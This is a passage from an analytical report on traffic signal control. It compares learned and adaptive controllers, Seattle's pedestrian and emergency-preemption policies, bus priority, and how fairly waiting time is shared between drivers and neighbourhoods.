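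In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated 750 metres of a busy road at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where people on foot far outnumber cars. One policy controlled a junction and seven separate crossings. The team estimated demand at 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour, using Wi-Fi logs and 21 minutes of video.

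Their reward penalises both the number waiting and the longest wait. At a single crossing, the program multiplies the number of people waiting by the longest wait in seconds, divides by 10 and takes the exponential. Five people with a longest wait of 10 seconds give a penalty of e⁵, or about 148. If the longest wait doubles to 20 seconds, the penalty rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reward has a similar term for vehicles. The penalty therefore grows quickly if a policy leaves one group stranded, a protection the Manchester delay reward lacked.

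At twice the measured demand, the average pedestrian wait fell from 6.0 seconds under fixed-time control to 2.0 under the policy, and the average vehicle wait fell from 42.6 seconds to 20.5. At the measured demand, the policy did no better than leaving the seven crossings without signals and giving pedestrians the right of way, although that option led to more conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the gain over fixed-time control may come from walk phases too short for a real street, because the fixed plan gave each crossing the 16 seconds that US guidance calls for, while the policy could change the lights every 10 seconds, with 4 seconds of yellow.

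In *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one policy chose where to put the crossings while another learned to time them. The first policy replaced the road's seven crossings with four. The time people took to reach their nearest crossing fell by 18 percent, from 89.8 to 73.2 seconds. The published figure of 23 percent divides the difference by the shorter time. Pedestrians waited an average of 1.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 under fixed-time control, and vehicles waited 9.9 seconds, compared with 28.4.

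One test added a fifth crossing without retraining the controllers. Pedestrians still waited only 1.4 seconds under the policy trained on many layouts, but 55 seconds under one trained only on the final layout. So routinely repainting a street could break a controller that had worked well. Both campus studies assume perfect sensing and cover the same road, and the later one doesn't model people crossing against the light.

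Controllers that don't use learning can also take pedestrians into account. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes one version of max pressure that adds waiting pedestrians to the pressure calculation, and another that uses a tolerance time for how long people will wait. In simulations, a shorter tolerance time cut pedestrian delay substantially but reduced vehicle throughput and increased vehicle delay. The joint gains at Charlotte came from replacing a poor plan, but when a signal is already well timed, giving one group more time usually means taking it from another.

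### SCOOT on Mercer Street

Seattle provides a real example of how a vehicle measure can affect a street. In spring 2017, the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) introduced SCOOT, an adaptive signal system that does not use a learned policy, on and around Mercer Street, a main route to the Interstate 5 freeway. SDOT's *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving* (2017) describes 32 signals with vehicle detectors in every lane and an aim of minimising overall delay.

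Pedestrians noticed the change to adaptive signals within days. *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) reported walk signals that ended sooner or didn't appear for two or more cycles, and waits of over three minutes to cross. Some people gave up, and others crossed against the light. At one signal, local campaigners timed 11 seconds for people walking and 55 for the cars beside them.

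SDOT gave its reasons in *Adapting to Mercer Street*. The signals could detect cars, buses and bicycles, but they could detect pedestrians only through the push button. Showing a walk signal every cycle, even when nobody was waiting, would slow everyone else, including people crossing the adjacent streets. The department had shortened the walk signal to improve traffic flow, but anyone who pressed the button still got the minimum time needed to cross. It also said people had more opportunities to cross Mercer than before.

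About two months after the launch, SDOT lengthened the walk signal at six junctions. According to SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer*, the signal went from 7 to 15 seconds at three of them and from 7 to 40 seconds at the other three. Over the next two weeks, SDOT saw no negative effect on travel times along Mercer.

These crossings run alongside Mercer, across its side streets, so people use them while Mercer's traffic has a green light. Engineers based the new walk times on how much green SCOOT was already giving that traffic. The short walk signal had therefore made people wait during a green that was going to last anyway.

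The benefit to pedestrians can be large. If the cycle lasts C seconds, the walk signal shows for W of them, and people arrive at random, then a share (C − W)/C of them arrive outside the walk signal and wait (C − W)/2 seconds on average. The average wait over everyone is

(C − W)² / (2C)

With a 90-second cycle, pedestrians wait an average of 38 seconds if the walk signal lasts 7 seconds, and 14 seconds if it lasts 40. These averages assume that the walk signal appears every cycle. Where people have to press a button, those who press too late wait for the next cycle.

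How much drivers gained depends on whose figures one uses:

- Seattle Transit Blog's *Mercer Corridor Project Shows There Are No Silver Bullets* (2017) gives SDOT's early data for the evening peak, in which eastbound trips were 2.7 minutes shorter. Westbound traffic did slightly worse.
- In FOX 13 Seattle's *Million dollars a minute?*, SDOT's director put the eastbound saving at three and a half minutes at most, for a system that cost nearly $4 million.
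- Siemens' *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017) reports 6.2 minutes for the eastbound evening peak. Siemens sold the system to the city.

The Siemens figure compares 16 weekdays in March with a period from late March to early August. Summer traffic or fine-tuning after the launch could explain part of the difference, so the larger saving does not necessarily contradict the earlier ones.

None of these figures includes pedestrians. According to Ostrow, SDOT's before-and-after evaluation didn't measure the effect on them. During a walking tour with local groups that May, the department said it was willing to include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. A year later, Ostrow (2018) wrote in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* that the department still wasn't measuring pedestrian delay.

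SCOOT quite possibly reduced total person delay. Siemens counted 8,785 eastbound vehicles in the three-hour evening peak. If every one drove the whole route and saved 2.7 minutes, they saved about 23,700 minutes in total. To cancel that out, 23,700 people on foot would each have had to wait an extra minute. The real saving was smaller, because many of those vehicles surely drove only part of the route, and this was the direction and time of day with the largest gain. But without a count of pedestrians and their waits, neither the city nor its critics could show whether total person delay rose or fell.

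Even a favourable total wouldn't have answered all the complaints. Ostrow's 2018 article quotes guidance from the National Association of City Transportation Officials that adaptive control should be limited to suburbs and event venues, partly because it can lengthen cycles. People who can't predict when a signal will change may also take risks, which measures of delay don't capture.

### When a push button makes sense

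Engineers have a good argument for push buttons where few people walk. Suppose the cars on a side street need 8 seconds of green, while someone crossing a 60-foot main street needs 24. Each time the longer green runs with nobody crossing, the main street loses 16 seconds of green. A 90-second cycle repeats 40 times an hour, so where almost nobody crosses, pedestrian recall would waste nearly 11 minutes of main-street green every hour. Drivers, bus passengers and people walking along the main street all lose that time.

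The argument weakens quickly as more people walk. If pedestrians arrive independently at an average of n an hour, the share of cycles with at least one arrival is 1 − e^(−n/40).

| Pedestrians an hour | Cycles with someone waiting | Main-street green saved by a button, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46% | 5.7 minutes |
| 100 | 92% | Under 1 minute |

At 100 pedestrians an hour, the crossing button saves very little time, and anyone who doesn't know to press it misses a chance to cross. People with low vision may have trouble finding it.

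A short walk signal also makes sense because people only need time to step off the kerb before the clearance time begins. Each extra second of walk signal across a wide main street may lengthen the side street's green and take time from everyone else. On the crossings alongside Mercer, a longer walk signal would not have taken time from others, so the short one made pedestrians wait longer without that benefit.

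### Seattle changes the default

Seattle adopted a new signal timing policy in January 2021. Emery, Chang and Rasmussen (2021), in *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing*, write that engineers had for decades valued vehicle throughput at the expense of people walking and cycling. The policy makes pedestrian recall the default in Seattle's denser districts, which contain about 65 percent of the city's signals. Engineers can keep the buttons where fewer than 25 people cross an hour, where recall would delay buses and trains by more than 20 seconds a cycle, or where the button allows a cycle shorter than 70 seconds.

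Elsewhere, they consider recall if people press the button in at least half of all cycles for most of the day, or if more than 100 people an hour cross the main street for at least four hours. They also consider it where the average vehicle green is already within 5 seconds of the time a pedestrian needs, since recall changes the signal timing very little there. These thresholds fit the arithmetic above well.

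The policy also lowers the walking speed used to calculate clearance times from 3.5 to 3 feet per second, which adds 3 seconds on a 60-foot crossing. It limits the normal cycle to 90 seconds downtown and up to 180 seconds on industrial streets. Emery and colleagues accept that recall and slower walking speeds may increase delay for everyone in some places, including pedestrians.

Seattle Bike Blog's *Proposed Signal Policy Could Mean More Long Waits At Intersections* (2020) argued that the plan fell short of its promise to put moving people ahead of moving vehicles. The plan's weak point is its cycle limits, which allow up to 150 seconds on the main streets of some neighbourhood centres. Someone who just misses a walk signal there can wait almost that long even with recall, so the permitted cycle length matters as much as whether pedestrians have to press a button.

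Recall mainly affects how long pedestrians wait. To reduce collisions, the city has used leading pedestrian intervals, which show the walk signal a few seconds before cars get green, so that people are already in the crossing when drivers start to turn. SDOT's *We've completed pedestrian-first crosswalk safety goal six months early* (2020) reports 250 junctions with this head start, and 48 percent fewer people hit by cars while crossing there. If the city picked junctions after unusually bad years, some of that fall would have happened anyway. A reward based on delay would still leave out the safety benefit and penalise the head start because it makes cars wait longer.

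Cameras may eventually settle part of the argument about buttons, because a signal that detects waiting pedestrians can serve them without running walk phases nobody uses. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025) describes video detection of pedestrians and cyclists that worked reliably. A second system was meant to lengthen the crossing time when a crowd arrived, but the signal controller couldn't handle several systems at once, and the city never fully tested the feature. Other cities with adaptive signals have written separate rules for pedestrians. Bellevue, near Seattle, runs more than 200 signals on SCATS. It published its *Bellevue Pedestrian Signal Operations Guidelines* in 2023 and updated them in 2025.

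By October 2025, Seattle's policy prioritized pedestrian recall citywide, a change SDOT says the crowd-detection pilot influenced. The policy doesn't guarantee recall at every signal, and SDOT doesn't say how many signals now use it. The same project put six signals on 15th Avenue NE under a new adaptive system. SDOT reports that vehicle travel times there improved by up to 11 percent and became 15 to 20 percent more reliable, but it doesn't report how long people waited to cross.

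## Emergency vehicles and buses

A reward based on vehicle delay gives an ambulance's delay the same weight as any other vehicle's. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass through a junction in an hour, and one is an ambulance that waits 60 seconds at a red light. Its wait adds 0.03 seconds to the average delay. Giving it an immediate green might hold 15 cars for 10 seconds each, which adds 0.075 seconds. The controller therefore scores better by making the ambulance wait.

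Person delay has the same problem. If the ambulance carries three people and the cars carry 22, its wait adds 180 person-seconds and theirs adds 220. These totals count a second of the patient's time the same as a second of anyone else's. *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the survival rate from cardiac arrest drops 7 to 10 percent with every minute without treatment. A wire loop in the road can't detect that an ambulance is answering a cardiac arrest call, although the dispatcher may know.

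The city has to supply that value itself, either as a term in the reward or as a rule that overrides normal timing. When *SIGMA* (2026) removed the emergency term from its controller's objective, the controller responded to emergency vehicles much less effectively.

### Preemption, step by step

Most cities that give emergency vehicles a green light do it with a rule, called preemption, that interrupts normal timing:

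1. **Request.** According to FHWA, some systems use a transmitter on the vehicle and a receiver at each junction. Newer ones use dispatch data and the vehicle's tracked location.
2. **Check.** The system works out which approach the vehicle is on and whether another request is already active. It must also authenticate each request, so that only authorised vehicles can change the lights.
3. **Safe end of the current phase.** The controller runs the yellow and red clearance in full before it changes the green.
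4. **Green held.** The vehicle's approach keeps its green until the vehicle passes a check-out point just beyond the junction, or until the request times out. TxDOT's *Preemption Sequence*, which covers signals near railway crossings, calls holding a single phase "dwell".
5. **Recovery.** The controller serves a chosen exit phase and works its way back to the normal plan.

Safely ending the conflicting green can take longer than the ambulance takes to arrive. Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, describe a common arrangement in which the vehicle's request for a green starts about 1,000 feet from the stop line. At 40 mph, an ambulance covers that distance in 17 seconds. A pedestrian who has just started across a 60-foot main street also needs 17 seconds to finish, and yellow and red clearance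 take about 5 more. The ambulance therefore arrives about 5 seconds before its green, and any queue ahead of it still has to move.

Cutting the pedestrian's time short would save seconds but put the pedestrian at risk. When the US national manual allowed this for every kind of preemption, the NCUTCD, a committee that advises on the manual, recommended allowing it only for trains and boats. Emergency vehicles can generally slow down, stop or change course.

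A fixed check-in point also fails when it is most needed, because if the queue stretches back past the point, the ambulance gets stuck before it can trigger the request.

### What recovery costs other road users

Holding one approach on green puts the signal out of step with its neighbours. If a preemption leaves a signal with a 90-second cycle 40 seconds behind, and it can make up 10 seconds per cycle, it needs four cycles, or about six minutes, to recover. During that time, groups of cars from the previous junction keep arriving on red, and another ambulance may start the process again.

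Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, cite research in which each poorly coordinated preemption added 18 to 32 seconds of delay per cross-street vehicle. At that rate, forty vehicles would lose a total of 12 to 21 minutes. In the EMVLight simulations, one emergency trip with conventional preemption raised the average travel time on a busy grid of 25 junctions by 6 to 11 percent, depending on the traffic pattern.

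Preemption is still worthwhile for a cardiac arrest despite these drawbacks, but they make it wasteful to start the green too early or to use preemption for calls that aren't urgent.

### Bus priority

Priority changes the timing less and is meant to keep the signal coordinated with its neighbours. Caltrans' *Traffic Operations Manual* (2025) describes two common methods. A green extension keeps the light green longer for a bus that would otherwise just miss it, and an early green shortens the red for a bus that is already due to stop at the light.

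Extending a green usually saves buses more time than starting it early, for the same loss of green on the side street. Suppose the bus's street has 40 seconds of green and 50 of red in a 90-second cycle, and the signal can move 10 seconds of green from the side street to the bus. An extension helps only the one bus in nine that arrives in the 10 seconds after the green would have ended, but it saves that bus an average of 45 seconds. An early green helps the four in nine that arrive later in the red, but it saves each of them at most 10 seconds.

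An operator might grant signal priority only to buses more than two minutes late, since a bus running early may have to wait at a later stop anyway. When requests conflict, a server following the US technical standard that Caltrans describes ranks them by vehicle class and then by level within the class, so an express bus can outrank a local one.

Signal priority works poorly when buses share a congested lane with cars, because a longer green doesn't help a bus stuck far back in the queue. It also works poorly when the bus stop is just before the signal, since passengers may still be boarding when the extra green ends. Caltrans counted nearly 500 signals with active bus priority on California's state highways in July 2024, 78 percent of them in the Bay Area.

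One way for a learned controller to give buses priority is to switch to a separate policy when a bus comes within radio range. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024) trained such a policy in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*. In simulation, it cut bus travel time by about 21 percent with little effect on other traffic, even with the junction at 95 percent of capacity. It did only slightly better than actuated control with ordinary bus priority, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving buses priority rather than from using a learned policy to do it.

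*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) includes bus delay in the reward, with a weight between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to the delay of all vehicles. The network takes the weight as an input, so engineers can change it without retraining. The reward also penalises the delay of the worst-hit drivers.

### EMVLight puts the ambulance in the reward

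In EMVLight, Su and colleagues gave each signal one of three rewards, depending on where the emergency vehicle was, rather than adding a separate preemption rule. Pressure, as in PressLight, measures how full the roads into an intersection are compared with the roads out, but here it is averaged over the entering lanes.

| Signal | Reward every 5 seconds |
|---|---|
| The one the emergency vehicle is approaching | −1 |
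| The next one on its route | −(half the pressure + half the average fullness of the lanes the vehicle is about to enter) |
| Every other signal | −pressure |

The constant penalty lasts until the vehicle gets through, so a signal scores best by letting it pass quickly. The next signal earns a better reward by clearing the road before the vehicle arrives, which a fixed check-in point can't do. Each signal's reward also includes a share of the rewards at other junctions, which shrinks with distance, so a signal has less to gain by pushing its queue onto another junction.

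EMVLight chooses the emergency vehicle's route while it controls the signals. Each junction stores an estimate of the remaining driving time to the destination and updates it using its neighbours' estimates. If one neighbouring junction is 40 seconds away and the destination is 90 seconds beyond it, while another is 20 seconds away and the destination is 100 seconds beyond that, the vehicle heads for the second, because the total is 120 seconds rather than 130.

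In a simulation of a 48-junction network in Manhattan, the emergency trip averaged 293 seconds under EMVLight. It averaged 501 seconds under the fastest alternative, which combined conventional preemption, another learned controller and a route updated every 50 seconds. Average travel time for all vehicles that finished their trips also fell, from 863 seconds to 782.

The size of the gain depends on how the simulation treats cars that pull over. On a two-lane road that normally holds 40 vehicles, with room for 8 more on the shoulder, cars can clear one lane if there are no more than 28 of them, and the ambulance drives at full speed. With 29, it moves slowly with the traffic. On a real street the change would be more gradual, so removing the last few cars would bring a smaller benefit. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas*, a 2025 account of the same system, leaves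 handling several emergency vehicles at once to future work.

### Later designs

Su and colleagues (2026) criticise the type of training EMVLight uses because it needs millions of exploratory steps and produces a policy that dispatchers can't adjust. Their alternative learns from a fixed set of simulated traffic records. Each record lists a situation, an action and the total reward that followed, so the trained model can look for an action that fits the total a dispatcher requests.

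On a grid of 16 junctions, changing this one number raised the emergency vehicle's travel time from 72 to 138 seconds, while other drivers' average delay fell from 17 seconds to 5. A dispatcher could therefore ask for more disruption for a cardiac arrest than for a minor injury. The safety argument for this kind of training is weaker, because EMVLight also explored in a simulator, where it endangered nobody. The new simulator also does not model how drivers react to a siren.

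Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1, the language model used at ten junctions in China, with emergency vehicles in a simulation. When emergency vehicles made up 5 percent of traffic, their trips averaged 216 seconds under Traffic-R1 and 288 seconds under max pressure. Max pressure makes no allowance for emergency vehicles, so it is an easy baseline. The street trial measured queues and staff time but not emergency journeys.

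### Which design fails more safely

Engineers can anticipate how a preemption rule outside the policy will fail. If a request never arrives, the signal keeps running normally, and the crew can still use the siren and their legal authority to pass a red light. If a request gets stuck, the time limit ends it. An engineer can test both cases at the roadside in an afternoon.

Rewarding a controller for letting an ambulance through doesn't guarantee the ambulance a green light. In the EMVLight paper's worked example, a junction's pressure is about 0.3, so the penalty of 1 for delaying the ambulance is a strong incentive. But the policy may still choose wrongly in traffic unlike the traffic it was trained on. EMVLight can also change phase after 5 seconds, and its simulation has no pedestrians. On a real street, a separate limit would have to give pedestrians the 17 seconds they need to finish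 crossing.

When preemption ends, the learned policy takes over a junction with unusually long queues on some approaches, a situation that may have been rare in its training. Simulating preemptions during training would help, and the outside rule would still give ambulances priority.

Roy and colleagues combine learning with a rule, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. They simulated a busy road in Gwinnett County, Georgia, and searched for the latest moment when a request would still get the emergency vehicle through within about 2 seconds of its best time. A neural network for each junction then learned to predict that moment from detector readings, signal states and the vehicle's position. This is supervised learning, since the network is trained on known answers instead of by trying actions for a reward.

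The network can only make the request earlier. If it predicts nothing, the ordinary request still starts at 1,000 feet. When choosing between models, the team counted each second of missing preemption as ten times worse than a second of unnecessary preemption.

| Method | Average speed of the emergency vehicle | Time per mile at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 31.4 mph | 115 seconds |
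| Fixed check-in point | 34.4 mph | 105 seconds |
| Learned trigger with the fixed point as backup | 42.5 mph | 85 seconds |

The learned trigger's total preemption time was close to that of the search it copied, so it didn't gain its speed by holding side streets much longer than necessary. A bad prediction can still hold them too long, but it can't remove the protection the ambulance already had. This makes it the safest of the learned designs described here, although all of their emergency results come from simulation.

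### What Seattle's Green Wave achieved

Seattle has tested a preemption system called Green Wave on the street. It does not use a learned policy. It uses live dispatch data to turn signals green ahead of fire department vehicles in the University District. According to the city's summary, arrivals on green (the share of junctions a vehicle reaches while its light is green) "improved by 129 percent", but the underlying figures show a much smaller gain.

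According to the project's final report, SDOT's *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025), the share rose from 58.6 percent in August 2023 to 75.7 percent in the year from May 2024, an increase of 29 percent, or about one more green for every six junctions. The later share is 129 percent of the earlier one, which is probably where the summary's figure came from. Between August 2023 and August 2024, the share rose less, to 67 percent.

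Average speed rose from 17.3 to 25 mph on the two streets tested, which have 23 signals over about 2.25 miles. This 45 percent rise shortens a journey by 31 percent, from 3.5 minutes per mile to 2.4, although the report's opening summary describes responder times as more than 40 percent faster. The speed data come from Green Wave's own platform. They compare one August with a full year, so season and changes in the calls may account for part of the increase.

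SDOT had planned to measure travel time but used average speed instead. The evaluation doesn't include the time from an emergency call to the crew's arrival, or patient outcomes. Faulty controllers, setup errors and communications outages also prevented SDOT from measuring delay on side streets and whether traffic recovered within 15 minutes. The benefit to fire crews is plausible and perhaps large, but the delay to everyone else is unknown.

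San José's fire department records sensor data from its vehicles on the way to emergencies. The city found that the vehicles took around 10 seconds longer per junction at county signals without its centralised preemption than at signals with it. It attributes only some of that difference to preemption, since the junctions differ in other ways.

### Bus times on 15th Avenue

The Seattle project also measured how adaptive control, rather than bus priority, affected buses. SDOT switched off the adaptive system on 15th Avenue NE for one week, turned it back on for the next and compared three weekdays from each. With the system on, northbound buses in the late afternoon took 132 seconds to cover a stretch of about 0.3 miles, down from 167. Southbound buses between 5 and 9 am took 124 seconds, up 48 percent from 84, although southbound car journeys in the morning peak took 9 percent less time.

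SDOT suggests that differences in how long buses spent at stops explain the mixed result. That may be right, since three days is a short test and one slow boarding matters a lot over 0.3 miles. But faster car journeys don't guarantee faster buses. SDOT is now using Green Wave's cloud technology for bus priority. SDOT would need to record time at stops separately from time at signals to find out how much that helps.

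## Fairness between drivers and between neighbourhoods

Traffic signals make some drivers wait much longer than others, though nobody openly decides that those drivers' time matters less. Fairness here covers both how drivers at a junction share the waiting and which districts get well-run signals. Researchers have written a good deal about the first problem, but there is very little evidence about the second.

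### A busy road and a quiet street

Suppose a main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour in two lanes and a side street carries 60, all arriving at a steady rate. People crossing the main road need 24 seconds of side-street green, as in the earlier example, and the two phase changes take 5 seconds each. Main-road traffic is therefore stopped for 34 seconds whenever the side street gets a green. If the queue then clears at one vehicle a second, 17 vehicles stop, for an average of 17 seconds each. Each side-street green therefore adds 17 × 17 = 289 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road.

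One car a minute arrives on the side street. If its light stays red for r seconds, r/60 cars wait an average of r/2 seconds, or r²/120 vehicle-seconds in all. A controller that minimises total delay looks for the r that makes the delay per second of cycle as small as possible:

(289 + r²/120) / (r + 24)

The best value is 164 seconds. The table compares this with two remedies explained below. All figures are in seconds.

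| Rule | Longest side-street wait | Average wait, side street | Average wait, main road | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total delay | 164 | 71 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Cap the longest wait at 90 seconds | 90 | 36 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Add a penalty on squared waits | 74 | 28 | 8.9 | 9.8 |

Under the first rule, a side-street driver who just misses the green waits almost three minutes, while each main-road driver saves 3 seconds compared with the cap. The longest wait grows as the side street gets quieter, reaching nearly six minutes with 15 cars an hour instead of 60. But a total-delay reward doesn't always cause such long waits. If nobody is crossing on foot and 5 seconds of green is enough, a side street with 60 cars an hour gets a green more often, and the longest wait is 77 seconds.

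Serving the approach with the most vehicles can be just as hard on the side street. If traffic on the main road travels at 15 metres per second, a sensor covering 150 metres of it always detects three or four moving cars. The side street gets a green only when it has four cars, and by then the first has waited three minutes. With 300 metres of coverage, the side street needs seven cars and the first waits six minutes, so extending the sensor's range on the main road lengthens the wait on the side street. Real traffic has gaps that would let the side street in sooner. If the rule counts only stopped cars, it favours the side street instead, because one car waiting there is enough to get a green when no cars are stopped on the main road.

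Few tests of learned controllers would reveal such waits. Song and colleagues ran their shared policy at 13 signals in a row, with 800 vehicles an hour on the main road and 100 on each side-road approach, but they didn't report how long drivers on the side roads waited. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) studied junctions where automated cars, rather than signals, control who goes. At these junctions, a method with no fairness term left vehicles stranded for 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of automated cars.

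### Penalising long waits

One remedy is to make long waits count for more in the reward. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, use a reward in which each waiting vehicle adds a penalty every second of

1 + α(2d − 1)

where d is the number of seconds it has waited so far and α sets the importance of fairness. Over a wait of w seconds, this adds up to w + αw², so one long wait costs far more than several short ones, as it does under a waiting-time reward whose clock starts when a car stops. The last row of the table uses this penalty with α at 2.

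Raeis and Leon-Garcia also included the total waiting time on each approach in the state, information the Manchester controllers lacked. This requires no special sensor because the total can be calculated from successive queue counts.

The reward was tested at a simulated junction where cars came in bursts, with about 720 vehicles an hour in each direction on the main road and 240 on the side road. Raising α from 0 to 2 clearly reduced the longest wait and the wait that 95 percent of vehicles stayed under. With α at 2, the longest wait on the main road was also shorter than under max pressure, and results on the side road were about as good. The results appear as graphs, with no number for how much fairness added to the average wait.

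Raeis and Leon-Garcia also trained a controller on a different idea of fairness, in which each road should account for a fixed share of the vehicles served. They gave the main road a weight of 1.5 and the side road a weight of 1, then let side-road traffic surge from 360 to 900 vehicles an hour in each direction. Under max pressure, the surges disrupted traffic on the main road. The new controller's version of fairness protected the busier road from these surges and kept its flow steady, and average waits were shorter on both roads than under max pressure.

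A penalty on inequality alone can backfire. Jain's index, borrowed from communication networks, measures how equal a set of N waits is:

J = (Σw)² / (N · Σw²)

Four drivers who wait 10, 10, 10 and 90 seconds give an index of 0.43. If all four wait 90 seconds, the index is a perfect 1, even though three drivers are much worse off and the fourth is no better off. Sim2Signal's first fairness objective had a similar flaw, since gridlock affected every approach equally. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn against pursuing a high index for this reason. Their own reward avoids the problem because every extra second of waiting increases the penalty.

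*FairLight* (2023) describes a controller that chooses a phase and then how long it stays green. The paper bases its fairness index on a measure of user satisfaction. Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) explain in *FairSCOSCA* that FairLight assesses fairness by how much relative delay (delay divided by travel time) varies between vehicles. A 60-second delay is half of a two-minute trip but a twentieth of a 20-minute one, so this measure gives more weight to delays on short trips. According to its abstract, FairLight improved both fairness and average travel time compared with other learned controllers.

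### Setting a limit

A penalty requires someone to choose α, and few councillors would have a view on whether it should be 1 or 2. A cap on the longest wait is easier to discuss because it is a number of seconds. In *Vehicle-Level Fairness-Oriented Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train signals to move traffic as efficiently as possible while keeping the longest wait within a limit. They see no need to make waits as equal as possible if nobody waits too long.

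This is called constrained training, and it usually relies on a weight that adjusts itself. With a 90-second limit, the program maximises

reward − λ × (longest wait − 90)

If the longest wait is 120 seconds, λ rises after each update, which increases the penalty for exceeding the 90-second limit. Once the wait drops below 90 seconds, λ falls again and the program gives more weight to efficiency. This means nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. However, the policy may not have learned to keep within the limit in every situation, so unusual traffic could still leave someone waiting longer.

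In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) used the same technique with limits on the signals instead of on waits. One limit is on how long a light can stay green, and two others are on how many times in a row the controller can skip a phase or an individual light. The skip counts go up only when the phase changes, so without the limit on green time, a signal could keep the main road green forever and not break either of the other two.

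An average can also hide a neglected street. Satheesh and Powell train their method with a penalty based on the share of lights in violation, averaged over the whole network. In their simulation of 48 New York junctions with 12 lights each, a single light that never turned green would raise that share by 1 in 576. They acknowledge that their method can't correct violations at individual junctions.

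### What fairness costs in delay

In the worked example, the cap adds 1.1 seconds to the average wait and the squared penalty adds 2.0. Some increase is unavoidable because the first rule already achieves the lowest possible total delay. Several papers nevertheless report that fairness adds no delay or even reduces it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that their limit maintained average efficiency, and *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* (2023) reports shorter travel times. These claims can both be true only if the controllers used for comparison had not reached the minimum delay. That is plausible, since learned controllers often fall well short of the best policy, but part of the gain would then come from better training.

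Satheesh and Powell's figures don't show how much a limit raises average delay either. Average delay was 3 to 16 percent lower with their training method than with three others, but those also penalised controllers for breaking the limits. A fair test would be to train the same controller with and without a limit, and report both the average and the longest wait on each approach.

Riehl and colleagues come closer to such a test, though without learning. They simulated five signals on Schorndorfer Strasse, a main road in Esslingen, Germany, using traffic from an afternoon peak in March 2024. Because the exact workings of SCOOT and SCATS are commercial secrets, they wrote a stand-in based on published descriptions. They then made two changes to it, one at a time:

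- One gives the busiest phase less extra green when cars on other approaches have built up long waits.
- The other ends a green a few seconds early if a car has just arrived at a red light and faces a long wait. The shortened phase gets its time back in the next cycle.

In the paper's overall results, the average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds with the first change. But in its breakdown by road, the average rose from 135 to 143 seconds for drivers starting on the main road and from 141 to 144 for those starting on side roads. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so it is unclear whether the change reduced or increased delays. The longest delay fell from 878 to 852 seconds in the overall results, but that drop is too small to matter because the longest delay varied by about 300 seconds from run to run.

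The comparison between the unmodified controllers is more convincing because both sets of figures agree. In the overall results, the average delay was 127 seconds under the SCOOT and SCATS stand-in, with a longest delay of 878 seconds, compared with 145 and 1,247 seconds under max pressure. Riehl and colleagues think the older systems protect side roads because they measure how fully traffic uses each green. Two cars can fill most of a 5-second green, so a quiet street can register as nearly saturated and keep its share of green time. Max pressure compares numbers of vehicles, so two cars are rarely enough to get the green.

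### Which neighbourhoods gain

Even if drivers waited equally long at every junction, some districts would still have better signals than others. A city chooses where to install detectors, which plans to update and which faults to fix first. Hardly anyone has measured how those choices differ by residents' income or race.

The most direct evidence comes from a small study that is more than ten years old. *Crossing Rainier Avenue* (Bronnum, Brundage and colleagues, 2013) timed six junctions in Seattle for a total of 21.5 hours. Two were in Ballard, where median household income was about $72,000 and 15 percent of residents were not white. The other four were in Columbia City and Rainier Beach, where incomes were about $46,000 to $48,000 and 67 to 74 percent of residents were not white. Traffic volumes were similar, but people had significantly less time to cross in the two poorer districts.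 They did not wait significantly longer for the walk signal.

KUOW's *Seattle To Let Pedestrians Walk More Slowly* reports that students found pedestrians had to walk at 2.4 feet per second in Ballard and 3.7 on Rainier Avenue to finish crossing before the signal changed. At those speeds, a 60-foot crossing would take 25 seconds in Ballard and 16 on Rainier Avenue. Dongho Chang, the city's traffic engineer, disputed the conclusion and told KUOW that the timing was "exactly the same" in both places. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the federal standard Chang cited sets a walking speed for the clearance time, whereas the students also counted the walk signal, which can be longer at one crossing than another.

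The students wrote that their results can't be generalised and don't show a direct link between income and signal timing. Rainier Avenue is a major freight route with wider crossings, so the type of road could explain the difference. The difference would still harm people who live beside the road and have to cross it. Rainier separates dense housing from the main public transport stops and carries commuters from the suburbs to downtown. The city chose it as one of the first streets to get crossing times based on slower walking speeds.

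New York City's *Equity and Street Safety* compares street improvement projects from 2014 to 2023 with the income of each neighbourhood, and finds that the poorest received the most per mile of street. This shows that a city can steer investment towards poorer districts when it tracks where its projects go, but the projects cover street design in general, so the result doesn't show which neighbourhoods got better signal timing.

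### Complaints, phones and through traffic

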